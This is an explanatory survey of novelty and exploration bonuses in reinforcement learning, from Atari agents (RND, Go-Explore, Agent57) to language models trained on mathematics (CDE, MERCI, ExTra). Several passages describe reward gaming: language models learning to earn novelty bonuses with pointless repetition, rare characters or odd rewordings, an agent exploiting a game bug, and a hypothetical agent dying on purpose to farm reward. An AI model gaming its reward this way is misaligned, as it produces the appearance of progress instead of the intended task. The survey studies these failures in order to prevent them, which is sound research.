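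For example, suppose an agent has tried one action 100 times with an average reward of 0.6, and another 4 times with an average of 0.3. With bonuses, the estimates are 0.7 and 0.8, so the agent tries the second action again. If its average reward stays at 0.3, its estimate with the bonus falls to 0.68 after three more attempts, and the agent returns to the first action. An ε-greedy agent would keep trying the second action at the same rate no matter how much evidence it had.

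Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB algorithm, published in 2008, adds this bonus to the estimated reward of each action in each state. For problems with a limited number of separate states, they proved a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy after a finite amount of experience. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no bonus that shrinks as fast as β/N can have such a guarantee. With β = 1, that bonus is only 0.01 after 100 visits, a tenth of the remaining uncertainty, so the agent may give up on a good action after a few unlucky tries.

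### Counting images that never repeat

Plain counts are of little use in a video game because almost every screen has a count of zero. A moving enemy can change a few pixels, so the screen counts as new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which also increases when the agent sees similar images.

They start with a density model, which learns from the images so far and assigns a probability to any image. The agent reads this probability twice, once before the model trains on the new image (ρ) and once after (ρ′). If the image were one of N̂ identical images among n̂ in total, these probabilities would be

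ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model assigns an image a probability of 0.02. If training on it once raises this to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 1.9, so the image is nearly new. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because one more example barely changed the model's estimate. Probabilities for real screens are far smaller, but the calculation is the same.

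The researchers shrank each screen to a grey image of 42 × 42 pixels and used a model that predicts each pixel from a few of its neighbours. Their bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where the 0.01 keeps the bonus finite for a completely new image. The largest possible bonus is 0.5, and the bonuses for the two images in the example would be about 0.036 and 0.0036.

One test of pseudo-counts used Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken alternately waited for 250,000 frames and walked for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero on the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the true count, even though the cars were in different places each time. It stayed much smaller than the true count, which reached 1,285, so pseudo-counts indicate relative familiarity better than actual numbers of visits.

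In Montezuma's Revenge, a DQN agent with this bonus had visited 15 rooms after 50 million frames, compared with two for the same agent without it. Its average score was 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. The agent also used a modified learning rule that factored in the actual return from each episode. Without this change, it still explored much more than the agent with no bonus, but its score soon fell.

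The learning algorithm also mattered. With the same kind of bonus, A3C averaged only 1,127 points after 200 million frames. It averaged 142.5 when each lost life ended the episode.

The density model must never assign a lower probability to an image just after training on it, or the pseudo-count becomes negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time. A model that keeps learning at the same speed would react strongly to each new example and make familiar images look new.

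### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, or RND, measures novelty without a density model. It uses two neural networks:

1. The target network starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each image x into a list of numbers, f(x), which has no particular meaning.
2. The predictor network sees the same image and tries to produce the same numbers. The agent trains it on the images it encounters.
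3. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, ‖predictor(x) − f(x)‖².

Suppose the target turns an image of the first room into (0.3, −0.7) and the untrained predictor gives (0.1, 0.1). The error is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. After many visits the predictor might give (0.28, −0.65), with an error of about 0.003. The error would still be large for an image of a room the agent has never seen, because the predictor has not been trained on anything like it.

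This works only if training on some images doesn't teach the predictor to copy the target on all images. Burda and colleagues tested this by training predictors on many images of handwritten zeros and varying numbers of images of another digit. The more images of the other digit a predictor was trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit. In principle, a powerful enough training method could find a perfect copy of the target, which would reduce every bonus to zero, but ordinary training didn't generalise that far.

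RND avoids one cause of the noisy television problem because it doesn't have to forecast random events. When the agent tosses a coin, the predictor sees the coin after it has landed and only has to reproduce the target's output for that image. There are two possible images, and each always produces the same output, so the error shrinks towards zero. The target is also a kind of network that the predictor can imitate, which removes errors caused by a model being too simple for its task. A television with millions of different pictures could still keep the agent watching for a long time, since each picture is new. The bonus would fade only as far as the predictor generalised from one picture to the next.

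RND's resistance to randomness mattered in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers used sticky actions, a standard way of making Atari games less predictable, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of its latest choice. They compared RND with an otherwise identical agent that predicted the next image after its action. That agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, a sticky action could determine which room it would see next, so it could never predict the outcome. The image-predicting agent averaged 400 points, and the RND agent averaged 8,152.

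The agents in this comparison trained for 1.97 billion frames, or more than a year of continuous play. PPO, the underlying learning algorithm, scored 2,497 without a bonus. RND agents often found 20 or more of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level. An agent with no task reward still found more than half of the rooms.

Part of this success came from how the researchers combined the two rewards. The agent estimated the future task reward and the future bonus separately. Its estimate of the task reward stopped at the end of a game, but its estimate of the bonus continued into the next one. If both had stopped, the agent would have overestimated the loss from a risky jump towards an unexplored room, because dying would have appeared to end all future discoveries. But if the task reward estimate had also continued, the agent could have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose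 and repeated this forever.

RND helped more in some hard games than in others. In Venture, it scored 1,859 and PPO scored 0. In Solaris, PPO did slightly better, and in Pitfall neither found any positive reward. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus encouraged local exploration more than planning. The level has six locked doors and four keys, and each key works only once. Two of the doors block the last room, so to reach it the agent must leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. The RND agent discovered this only rarely, by accident.

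The bonus also disappears as training continues. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback of RND, along with the need to initialise the random network properly. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, finds the same weakness in count-based bonuses. A bonus should fade once the agent knows a place well, but it can disappear before the agent has explored the areas beyond that place.

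### Returning to a promising state before exploring

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) traces the failures of novelty bonuses to two problems. It illustrates the first, which it calls detachment, with an agent that starts between two mazes. The agent explores half of the western maze, then wanders into the eastern one and explores all of it. By then it may have forgotten how to get back to the unexplored half of the western maze, and the bonus no longer leads it there because the agent has already used up the novelty along the way.

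The second problem, derailment, affects an agent that knows where to go. Most algorithms mix random actions into everything the agent does, and one wrong move can ruin a difficult route. If a route takes 200 exact actions and the agent makes a fatal random move on 1% of steps, it succeeds in about 13% of attempts. At 5%, it succeeds about once in 28,500 attempts.

Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping an archive of the places the agent has reached. Its first phase repeats these steps:

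1. Choose a place from the archive, preferring those that seem likely to lead somewhere new, such as places with few visits.
2. Return to it without any random actions.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
4. Add every new place to the archive, with the actions that led to it. If the agent has found a higher-scoring or equally good but shorter route to a known place, replace the old route.

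To decide which screens count as the same place, the researchers shrank each one to 11 × 8 pixels with only a few shades of grey. They used no neural network in this phase. After 1.2 billion frames, 57 of 100 runs had solved the first level.

A list of actions that works once will usually fail if anything in the game changes, so Go-Explore's second phase trains a neural network on the best routes it has found. The network first practises from a point near the end of a route. When it can match the route's score from there, training moves the starting point further back, until the network can play from the beginning. With sticky actions and random delays at the start, the resulting agents averaged 43,763 points, almost four times the previous record.

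Information about the character's position, room, level and keys raised the average to 666,474. Only the first phase used this information, so the final network still played from screen images.

The search also found a bug in the game that keeps the character in a treasure room where valuable gems continue to appear. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the highest-scoring route exploited this bug. The researchers removed those routes before training the network because they would have inflated the scores.

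### The dispute over saved games

Go-Explore returned to places in its archive by restoring a saved state of the game. This was fast, but other agents had to play their way back, and most also had to cope with randomness throughout training. When the Go-Explore team first announced its results, other researchers debated whether such resets were fair.

Ecoffet and colleagues reply that many real applications train in a simulator, which can restore its state, and that the reliability of the final policy is what matters in those cases. They accept that this argument fails where no simulator exists, and they limit their 2019 claims to tasks that require an agent to handle randomness only in testing. The scores are therefore valid, but for a different problem from the one that RND solved.

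| Method | Average score | Training frames | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without a bonus | 0.02 | 200 million | Random repeated actions |
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 3,439 | 100 million | Random repeated actions |
| RND | 8,152 | 1.97 billion | Sticky actions throughout |
| Go-Explore, from images alone | 43,763 | 1.2 billion, plus the second phase | Restores saved states, sticky actions in the second phase and in testing |

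*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to 11 Atari games that were hard to explore or in which agents still scored below humans. The final agents exceeded the average human score in all of them. In Pitfall, they averaged 6,954 points, while no earlier agent tested with sticky actions had scored above zero. Agents that used knowledge of the map averaged 1.7 million points in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million.

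They also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and received a reward only for success. Go-Explore found a way to reach every shelf, and the final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. An agent given a count-based bonus, with the same definition of a "place", never found the reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's first phase used. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Some of Go-Explore's advantage may again come from restoring saved states, which an ordinary bonus method doesn't do.

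The same paper answers this objection more directly with a version that trains a policy to travel to a chosen place. The agent can then return without a saved state and handle randomness throughout training. This version still uses the archive, which suggests that remembering promising places is useful even when the agent has to travel back to them.

### Novelty that comes back in every episode

*Never Give Up* (2020) stops the bonus from running out by combining two measures of novelty. One compares the current state with those stored from the same episode, so it changes with every step. The other changes slowly over all of training, as in RND.

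If an agent has walked through the same corridor in a thousand earlier episodes, the corridor's long-term novelty is low, but it counts as new again at the start of the next episode. The agent gets some bonus for passing through it and little for walking back and forth, so it has a reason to travel through familiar rooms to reach unfamiliar ones. The method compares states using features trained as in ICM, which tend to leave out parts of the image that the agent's actions don't affect.

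A bonus that returns in every episode can also keep distracting the agent from the task. Agent57, which DeepMind published later in 2020, addresses this by learning which exploration setting to use. Some settings weight novelty heavily, while others focus on the task reward and give more weight to distant rewards. A controller tries them during training and increasingly chooses those that have recently led to higher game scores. The agent can then explore little in a game with frequent rewards and much more in a game like Montezuma's Revenge.

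Agent57 scored above the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. However, Ecoffet and colleagues write in their 2020 paper that concurrent work, apparently Agent57, reached this milestone in easier and mostly deterministic versions of the games. Each of the two methods therefore had an advantage in its main experiments that the other lacked, so we can't tell from their scores which one explores better.

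### Whether the gains carry over to other games

Differences in learning algorithms, training time and test conditions make it hard to tell how much a bonus contributes. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed most of these differences. They added several bonuses, including pseudo-counts, ICM and RND, to Rainbow, an improved successor to DQN. They trained every agent for 200 million frames with sticky actions, tuning each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and then testing it on other games without further tuning.

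In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points, while agents with ε-greedy exploration alone did poorly. The pseudo-counts of 2016 did as well as the newer bonuses, scoring about 5,000 points. In the other hard games, bonuses and ε-greedy showed no visible difference, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy did best by a significant margin.

Taïga and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier progress in these games may have come from better learning algorithms. Researchers originally classified the games as hard to explore because DQN failed at them, but a stronger algorithm can learn more from the few rewards it finds.

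The researchers also tested the agents on the five games traditionally used for tuning, four of which are easy to explore. Pseudo-counts made the results worse in every game except Seaquest. RND and ICM matched ε-greedy but didn't beat it. In an easy game, the agent already finds plenty of task reward, so a bonus adds little information and can draw the agent away from scoring.

Bellemare and colleagues' results on 60 games had already suggested this. A3C with a bonus had a slightly higher median score than A3C alone, and it failed to learn in fewer games. But A3C alone had the best final score of three algorithms in 26 games, while A3C with the bonus had the best in 24. The bonus raised the score from 121 to 7,956 in Zaxxon but lowered it from 34,363 to 8,706 in Up and Down.

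The 2019 comparison trained RND on about a tenth of the frames used in its original experiments, and left out the separate estimates of task reward and bonus that had helped it there. A bonus that only helps after a billion frames would look useless in this test. The results are better evidence against using one bonus with fixed settings in every game than against novelty bonuses in general.

### When the bonus changes the best policy

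Count bonuses shrink towards zero, but they can shrink so slowly that an agent puts off reaching its goal for thousands of steps. Suppose an agent can either reach a goal worth 1, which ends the episode, or stay in a state that it has already visited 100 times. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, staying gives it a bonus of 0.1 at first and a discounted total of about 7.6. The agent does better by staying until it has visited the state about 10,000 times. A smaller β shortens this period but also weakens the incentive to explore.

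RND agents behaved similarly in Montezuma's Revenge. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began to take unnecessary risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull, walking between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues named this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that dangerous situations stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to survive, so the bonus for them lasts longer.

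Potential-based shaping can prevent such changes, but a novelty bonus depends on the agent's history and doesn't have the form the theorem requires. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three earlier workarounds on Montezuma's Revenge, using RND as the bonus.

Potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM, pays the bonuses as usual and takes them all back at the last step of the episode. The final deduction has to be large enough to make up for discounting:

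deduction = (discounted sum of all bonuses) / γ^(N−1)

where N is the number of steps. Suppose the agent earns a bonus of 0.01 at every step before the last and γ = 0.99. In an episode of 100 steps, the deduction is about 1.7. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000. PBIM had worked in small grid worlds, but in Montezuma's Revenge these deductions overwhelmed everything else the agent could learn, and it never scored a point. The researchers ran each version only once, though the arithmetic makes the failure unsurprising.

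Generalized Reward Matching subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay, which keeps the deductions small. A delay of one step worked best, but these agents still scored significantly lower than agents with ordinary RND. An agent that looks ahead has little reason to seek novelty if every bonus is soon cancelled.

The remaining method, PIES, from Behboudian and colleagues, gradually reduces the weight of the bonus to zero. Forbes and colleagues set the weight to reach zero halfway through training. The agents did well early on, but their scores fell quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Training with the task reward alone keeps the goal correct, but in this game it was apparently not enough to maintain the behaviour the agents had learned with the bonus.

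### Correcting the bonus only where it misleads

The new method, ADOPS, leaves the bonus alone unless it would change which actions look best. It relies on separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus, as RND does. At each step it compares the action with the agent's current policy:

- If the action is worse than the policy for the task, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action worse overall.
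- If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good overall.

Suppose the current policy has an expected task return of 1.0 and an expected bonus return of 5.0, for a total of 6.0. One action would reduce the task return to 0.6, but it gives an immediate bonus of 2.0 and leads to a state with a discounted future bonus of 4.9, for a total of 7.5. Without a correction, the agent would prefer this action. ADOPS reduces the immediate bonus to slightly below 0.5, which brings the total to just under 6.0. If the immediate bonus were only 0.2, the total would be 5.7, and ADOPS would leave the bonus unchanged.

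Earlier methods preserve the optimal policy by making the total bonus independent of the agent's actions. Under ADOPS, different actions can lead to different totals, as long as the actions keep the same ranking for the task. Forbes and colleagues prove that this preserves the optimal policies if the value estimates are accurate and training doesn't settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. The estimates are least likely to be accurate at the start of training, when the agent may not have found any task reward.

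The researchers therefore tested ADOPES, a variant that begins with the unmodified RND bonus and phases in the correction. It scored highest of all the methods, and its difference from RND was statistically significant (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). The other versions of ADOPS also scored higher than RND on average, but the paper reports a significant difference only for ADOPES. Because the researchers tested several variants on a single game, this is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the correction improves scores. The advantage over the earlier methods with a guarantee is much clearer, with p-values below 0.0001 against PIES.

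*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) also modifies RND. It draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which helps to analyse how the bonus shrinks and make it more consistent. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, although a neural network may give similar states similar distributions. Researchers were still building on RND seven years after its publication, even though Go-Explore had long since scored five times as much in Montezuma's Revenge. A likely reason is that a bonus can be added to almost any learning algorithm and needs neither an archive nor a game that can be saved and restored.

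## Novelty bonuses for mathematical reasoning in language models

When a language model trains on mathematics problems, its reward usually depends only on the final answer, which may come after thousands of words of reasoning. On a hard problem, the model may almost never earn that reward, just as early agents in Montezuma's Revenge almost never scored. Since 2025, researchers have adapted novelty bonuses to this setting. They mostly report gains of a few percentage points on fairly small models. Several of the bonuses disappear on problems the model can't yet solve.

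### Scoring a group of answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a reinforcement learning problem in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the question and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. The reward is typically 0 until the answer is complete, and the discount factor is usually 1.

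A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check of the finished answer. A program may compare the final number with the correct one, or run the model's code on a set of tests. DeepSeek-R1, a model released in 2025, made training with such rewards popular for mathematics.

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight, and GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the others:

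advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one answer in eight is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38.

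If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets all eight answers wrong with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the probability is over 99%. The model also learns nothing from very easy problems when all eight answers are correct, because every advantage is again 0.

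DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, keeps sampling until a group contains both right and wrong answers, which takes a lot of computation. When Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way in *ExTra*, DAPO needed about three batches of answers for every training step.

### How answers lose variety

Training with verifiable rewards also tends to make a model's answers more alike. Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose one model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time, while another always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher pass@1, at 50% against 10%. With 64 attempts, it still solves 50%, while the first solves about 99.9%. Varied answers are therefore useful to anyone who can check many of them and keep a correct one.

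Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, tracked this loss through training. They compared the number of problems a model had solved at least once so far with the number the original model solved when it wrote equally many answers. The model in training was ahead at first, because it quickly learned the problems it could already sometimes solve, but it later fell behind.

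The model also tried fewer different answers, even on problems it had never solved. GRPO makes no direct update on those problems, so the narrowing must have carried over from training on problems it had solved. This makes an unsolved problem harder to solve by luck, because the model keeps repeating the same wrong answers.

### Surprise at the model's own words

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a count-based bonus in *CDE*. They converted each solution into a short code, so that similar solutions would share a code, and counted how often each code appeared. Most solutions fell into the same or neighbouring codes. The Atari researchers had the opposite problem, because almost every screen counted as new.

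Their own method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration or CDE, uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) × the sum of log π(token | question and earlier tokens)

where π is the model's probability for each token it wrote. If every token had a probability of 0.9, B is about 0.11. If every token had a probability of 0.5, B is about 0.69.

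This differs from the prediction errors that reward curious agents in games, which shrink as the agent learns. A language model can keep B high by choosing its tokens more randomly, which could in effect recreate the noisy-television problem with the model as the source of the noise. If it picked every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, B would stay at about 11.5.

CDE therefore limits the bonus:

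total reward = r + ω × min( |r|/κ, αB )

The weight ω falls during training, α scales the surprise, and κ sets the cap. In the experiments α was 1 and κ was 3, so with ω = 1 a correct answer could earn at most 1.33.

A wrong answer can earn a bonus only if the designer gives it a nonzero score, because a score of 0 makes the cap 0. In their proof, Dai and colleagues score a wrong answer −1, which allows a bonus of up to one third. With ω = 1, a wrong answer whose tokens all had a probability of 0.9 then receives about −0.89, and a more surprising one receives up to −0.67. The total stays negative, and a confident mistake is penalized more than a hesitant one.

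However, GRPO uses only the differences in reward within the group. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, with seven earning −0.89 and the most surprising earning −0.67. If GRPO normalises these totals in the usual way, the surprising answer gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. The group now produces a training signal, but it trains the model to write an unusual wrong answer. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it analyses the rewards before normalisation.

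Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. CDE raised the average accuracy of a single answer from 48.2% with GRPO alone to 50.6%. On each of two years' problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, the gain was about 2.5 points. Pass@16 on the 2024 AIME rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, but that is a difference of only about two of the 30 problems.

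The bonus helped only when its weight decreased during training. With a constant weight, the average score was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high at first, then removed the bonus abruptly. Agents in Montezuma's Revenge had lost their skills as a bonus faded, but a language model that already solves many of its training problems probably earns enough task reward to keep its skills.

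CDE's bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In ordinary GRPO training, this difference was present at the start but gradually disappeared.

### Disagreement between critics

CDE has a second form for PPO, an algorithm that trains a critic to predict the reward from a partly written answer. The researchers gave the critic several outputs, called heads, and trained each on a different sample of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions:

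B = std( V₁, V₂, …, V_K )

If four heads predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the bonus is about 0.22. If they all predict 0.5, it is 0. The heads disagree most about text unlike anything they have trained on. Dai and colleagues prove that in a simplified class of problems, this disagreement approaches a count-based bonus. The bonus applies to each token and is capped at one third of the size of that token's advantage before the bonus.

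Average accuracy rose from 46.5% for PPO alone to 48.6% with 16 heads. Two heads made almost no difference, and four did about as well as 16. This bonus needed no schedule because the heads' outputs converged during training.

### Counting with coin flips

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MERCI, a count-based method that uses simulated coin flips to estimate how often the model has been in a state. Suppose a program flips a coin on every visit to a state, records heads as +1 and tails as −1, and averages the results. After one visit the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. Over many visits the heads and tails largely cancel, and after N visits the expected square of the average is 1/N.

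A neural network can do this averaging. It sees a state and tries to predict the flips, which is impossible, so the best it can do is learn their average. MERCI flips d = 20 coins per visit to reduce the noise, and the network's output f(s) then gives

(1/d) × ‖f(s)‖² ≈ 1/N(s)

Random network distillation also trains a network on random targets, but it measures novelty by the network's error. Here, the size of the network's output estimates the count directly. This network is a second copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so it can treat similar texts as partly the same state.

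The bonus for a whole answer combines these values:

B = √( (1/l) × the sum of (1/d)‖f(sᵢ)‖² over the selected tokens )

where l is the number of tokens in the answer. If an answer has 400 tokens, and 100 selected ones have an estimated count of 4 each, B is √(100 × 0.25 / 400), or 0.25. The formula adds the values before taking the square root because each stands for a variance, and the variances of independent errors add up. If every token has a variance of 1, the uncertainty of a 100-token answer is 10 by this method, while adding the square roots would give 100 and so favour long answers.

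MERCI then compares the bonuses within the group. An answer with a below-average bonus gets nothing extra, and the others get E, the number of standard deviations above the average. If A is the advantage from GRPO and c is a weight of up to 0.4, the new advantage is

- the smaller of A + cE and 1.5A, if A is zero or positive
- the smaller of A + cE and 0.5A, if A is negative.

Suppose again that one of eight answers is correct. If the correct answer has E = 1, its advantage rises from 2.65 to 3.05. For a wrong answer with E = 1, the advantage would rise from −0.38 to slightly above zero, but the cap limits it to −0.19. If all eight answers are wrong, A and the cap are both 0, so the bonus has no effect.

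MERCI raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy over six benchmarks to 42.2%, compared with 40.5% for GRPO. Average pass@k, with k between 8 and 256 depending on the benchmark, rose from a reported 65.8% to 67.4%. The six GRPO scores average 65.2%, so the pass@k gain may be a little larger. Most of it came from solving three more problems on the 2025 AIME and one more on the 2024 AIME. Pass@k fell slightly on three of the other four benchmarks.

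The gains in single-answer accuracy were more consistent, appearing on all six benchmarks. Added to DAPO, MERCI raised the average from 42.2% to 44.9%.

### Rare answers and different methods

Song and colleagues count final answers instead of reasoning. A model can write a practically unlimited number of solutions, but they found fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, even in a large sample. If the model has given answer a to problem x on N(x,a) occasions, the bonus is

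min( 1, √(1/N(x,a)) )

A model could collect this bonus by ending its usual reasoning with a strange number. The researchers prevent this by letting the bonus change only the reasoning, not the probability of the final answer given that reasoning.

With this bonus, models solved more of their training problems but didn't consistently do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus makes the model repeat answers that have already been marked wrong. Unlike another pull of a slot machine, repeating a wrong answer to a math problem gives no new information, because it will fail every time.

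They therefore subtracted a constant, such as 0.5, from the bonus. An answer the model has given once then gets a bonus of 0.5, one it has given four times gets 0, and one it has given 100 times gets −0.4. Because they added the bonus after GRPO's normalisation, the model still learns to avoid its most repeated wrong answers when the whole group fails. They switched the bonus off when the whole group succeeds, because otherwise it would penalise the correct answer for being common.

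The version that keeps a record of past answers improved results on new problems for both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Another version penalises repeated answers within the same group, and it gave a better balance between accuracy and variety at test time. The record mainly helps the model find solutions, because a model may try many answers during training and still finish with only one. The penalty within the group keeps the model's final behaviour varied.

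Counting final answers misses differences in method, since two unrelated proofs may end in the same number. *ExTra* rewards such differences. A separate small model converts each solution into a list of numbers called an embedding, which should be similar for texts with similar meaning. The bonus is

1 − (highest similarity to an earlier solution)

for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct solution with a similarity of 0.95 to an earlier one earns 0.05, and one whose closest match is 0.6 earns 0.4. The bonus keeps easy problems useful, because the advantages in an all-correct group are no longer zero. On a problem that the whole group fails, it adds nothing.

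With this bonus alone, Hu and colleagues raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on six benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1%, and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. They also compared three definitions of novelty within their full method, which includes a way of restarting from unfinished solutions:

| What counts as new | Accuracy of one answer | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the model found surprising | 49.4% | 67.9% |
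| Sequences of four tokens that are rare | 51.0% | 68.2% |
| An embedding far from earlier ones | 52.0% | 73.2% |

Embeddings did best, particularly on pass@16, which suggests that the other two measures partly reward rewording. The comparison may favour embeddings because the researchers designed the rest of the method around them. The result also seems to conflict with Dai and colleagues' finding that summaries of whole solutions are too alike for counting to distinguish them. Their codes were a cruder measure than the distance between two embeddings, which may explain the difference.

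*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes its bonus from the language model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes internally while reading or writing text. The bonus is large when earlier hidden states represent the new one poorly. A common formula is √(hᵀΛ⁻¹h), where h is the new hidden state as a list of numbers and the matrix Λ summarises the earlier ones. Suppose each state has two numbers and eight earlier solutions all gave (1, 0). Another (1, 0) earns about 0.33, while (0, 1) earns 1. If every hidden state pointed in one of a few separate directions, this would be almost the same as counting the earlier solutions in each direction.

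The bonus can also be used without training, to select a varied set of answers from those the model has already written. Dai and colleagues objected to this family of bonuses because inverting Λ takes a lot of computation when hidden states contain thousands of numbers.

### Novel but worthless text

Because strange answers are easier to write than good ones, a model may learn to earn a novelty bonus by writing them. Dai and colleagues warn that an unrestricted bonus could encourage surprising but low-quality text, so they cap the bonus and gradually reduce it. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues reward novelty only in correct answers.

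MERCI provides the clearest evidence that models can exploit a novelty bonus. It limits the bonus to the 30% of tokens with the highest novelty in each answer, and only where those tokens occur in continuous runs. A further filter removes the bonus for pointless repetition, unnecessary computer code and rare characters that the model writes only to earn it. When Zhang and colleagues removed this last filter, average accuracy fell to 38.9%, below the 40.5% of GRPO with no bonus. The bonus therefore depends on a hand-written list of things that shouldn't count as new, and a model could still earn it with something the list omits.

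Restricting the bonus to correct answers doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *ExTra*, which uses this restriction, setting the bonus weight to five times its default reduced accuracy to 41.6%, below the 47.1% of plain GRPO. A model that has found one correct solution can earn more reward by rewriting it in odd ways than by producing correct answers more reliably.

The risk is greater when the model trains without correct answers. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reward a model for reasoning that leads steadily to its own conclusion, and add a curiosity bonus for improbable text. They subtract a penalty so that a few extremely improbable tokens can't dominate the bonus. They also point out that an earlier approach, rewarding the most common answer in a group, would fully reward a model that answered "0" to every problem. The curiosity bonus works against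 this kind of collapse, but without correct answers, neither it nor the consistency reward can distinguish a good new idea from a bad one.

### Rewards for steps of a solution

Another way to deal with rare success is to reward parts of a solution before it is finished. This is shaping, and potential-based shaping suggests how to do it. Let the potential of an unfinished solution be the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there. With a discount factor of 1, the reward for a step is

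(chance of success after the step) − (chance of success before it)

Setlur and colleagues proposed measuring progress by such changes in 2024, in *Rewarding Progress*.

Suppose the model starts with a 10% chance of solving a problem. A good idea raises this to 40%, an algebra mistake lowers it to 20%, noticing the mistake raises it to 80%, and the last step gives the correct answer. Each step's reward is the change in this chance, so the rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. They add up to 0.9, which is the final reward of 1 minus the initial chance of 0.1. For any solution to this problem, the total is the final reward minus 0.1, so the step rewards can't change which solutions are best.

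If the reward were the sum of the chances of success at each step, a model that reached a point with an 80% chance could restate it ten times and earn 8 points, more than it would get for finishing. The bicycle circled its starting point because it, too, could collect rewards repeatedly without making progress. When only changes in the chance of success are rewarded, the model earns nothing for restating a point.

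Step rewards also require an algorithm that credits each step separately. If GRPO added them up and gave every token the same advantage, they would have no effect, because the totals differ from the final rewards by the same constant for every answer in the group. With separate credit, the algebra mistake becomes less likely and the correction more likely, even though both belong to a successful solution. A group with no correct answers can also become informative if some of its steps led closer to success than others.

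The hard part is estimating the chance of success. Yang and colleagues describe process reward models, which learn to grade individual steps. The first large effort relied on people to label the steps. Later projects estimated the chance automatically by having a model finish the solution many times from the same point and counting how often it succeeded. With 16 continuations and a true chance of 50%, this estimate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such estimates is almost 18 points. A step that improves the chance by 10 points would therefore often look harmful. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that automatic labels are often worse than human ones, and that a filter combining automatic estimates with a second kind of judgement improves the automatic labels.

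On the hardest problems, the method still often fails to detect progress. If the chance of success is 0.1% before a step and 1% after it, 16 continuations from each point will usually all fail, and the measured progress will be zero.

Hu and colleagues looked for a sign of progress that takes less compute to measure. They took 600 unfinished solutions to 22 problems, had the model finish each one 16 times, and compared the success rates with 21 possible indicators. The best indicator was the model's average uncertainty about its next token. Lower uncertainty went with a higher success rate, but the correlation was only −0.23. Similarity to the correct solution had almost no correlation with the success rate (−0.01).

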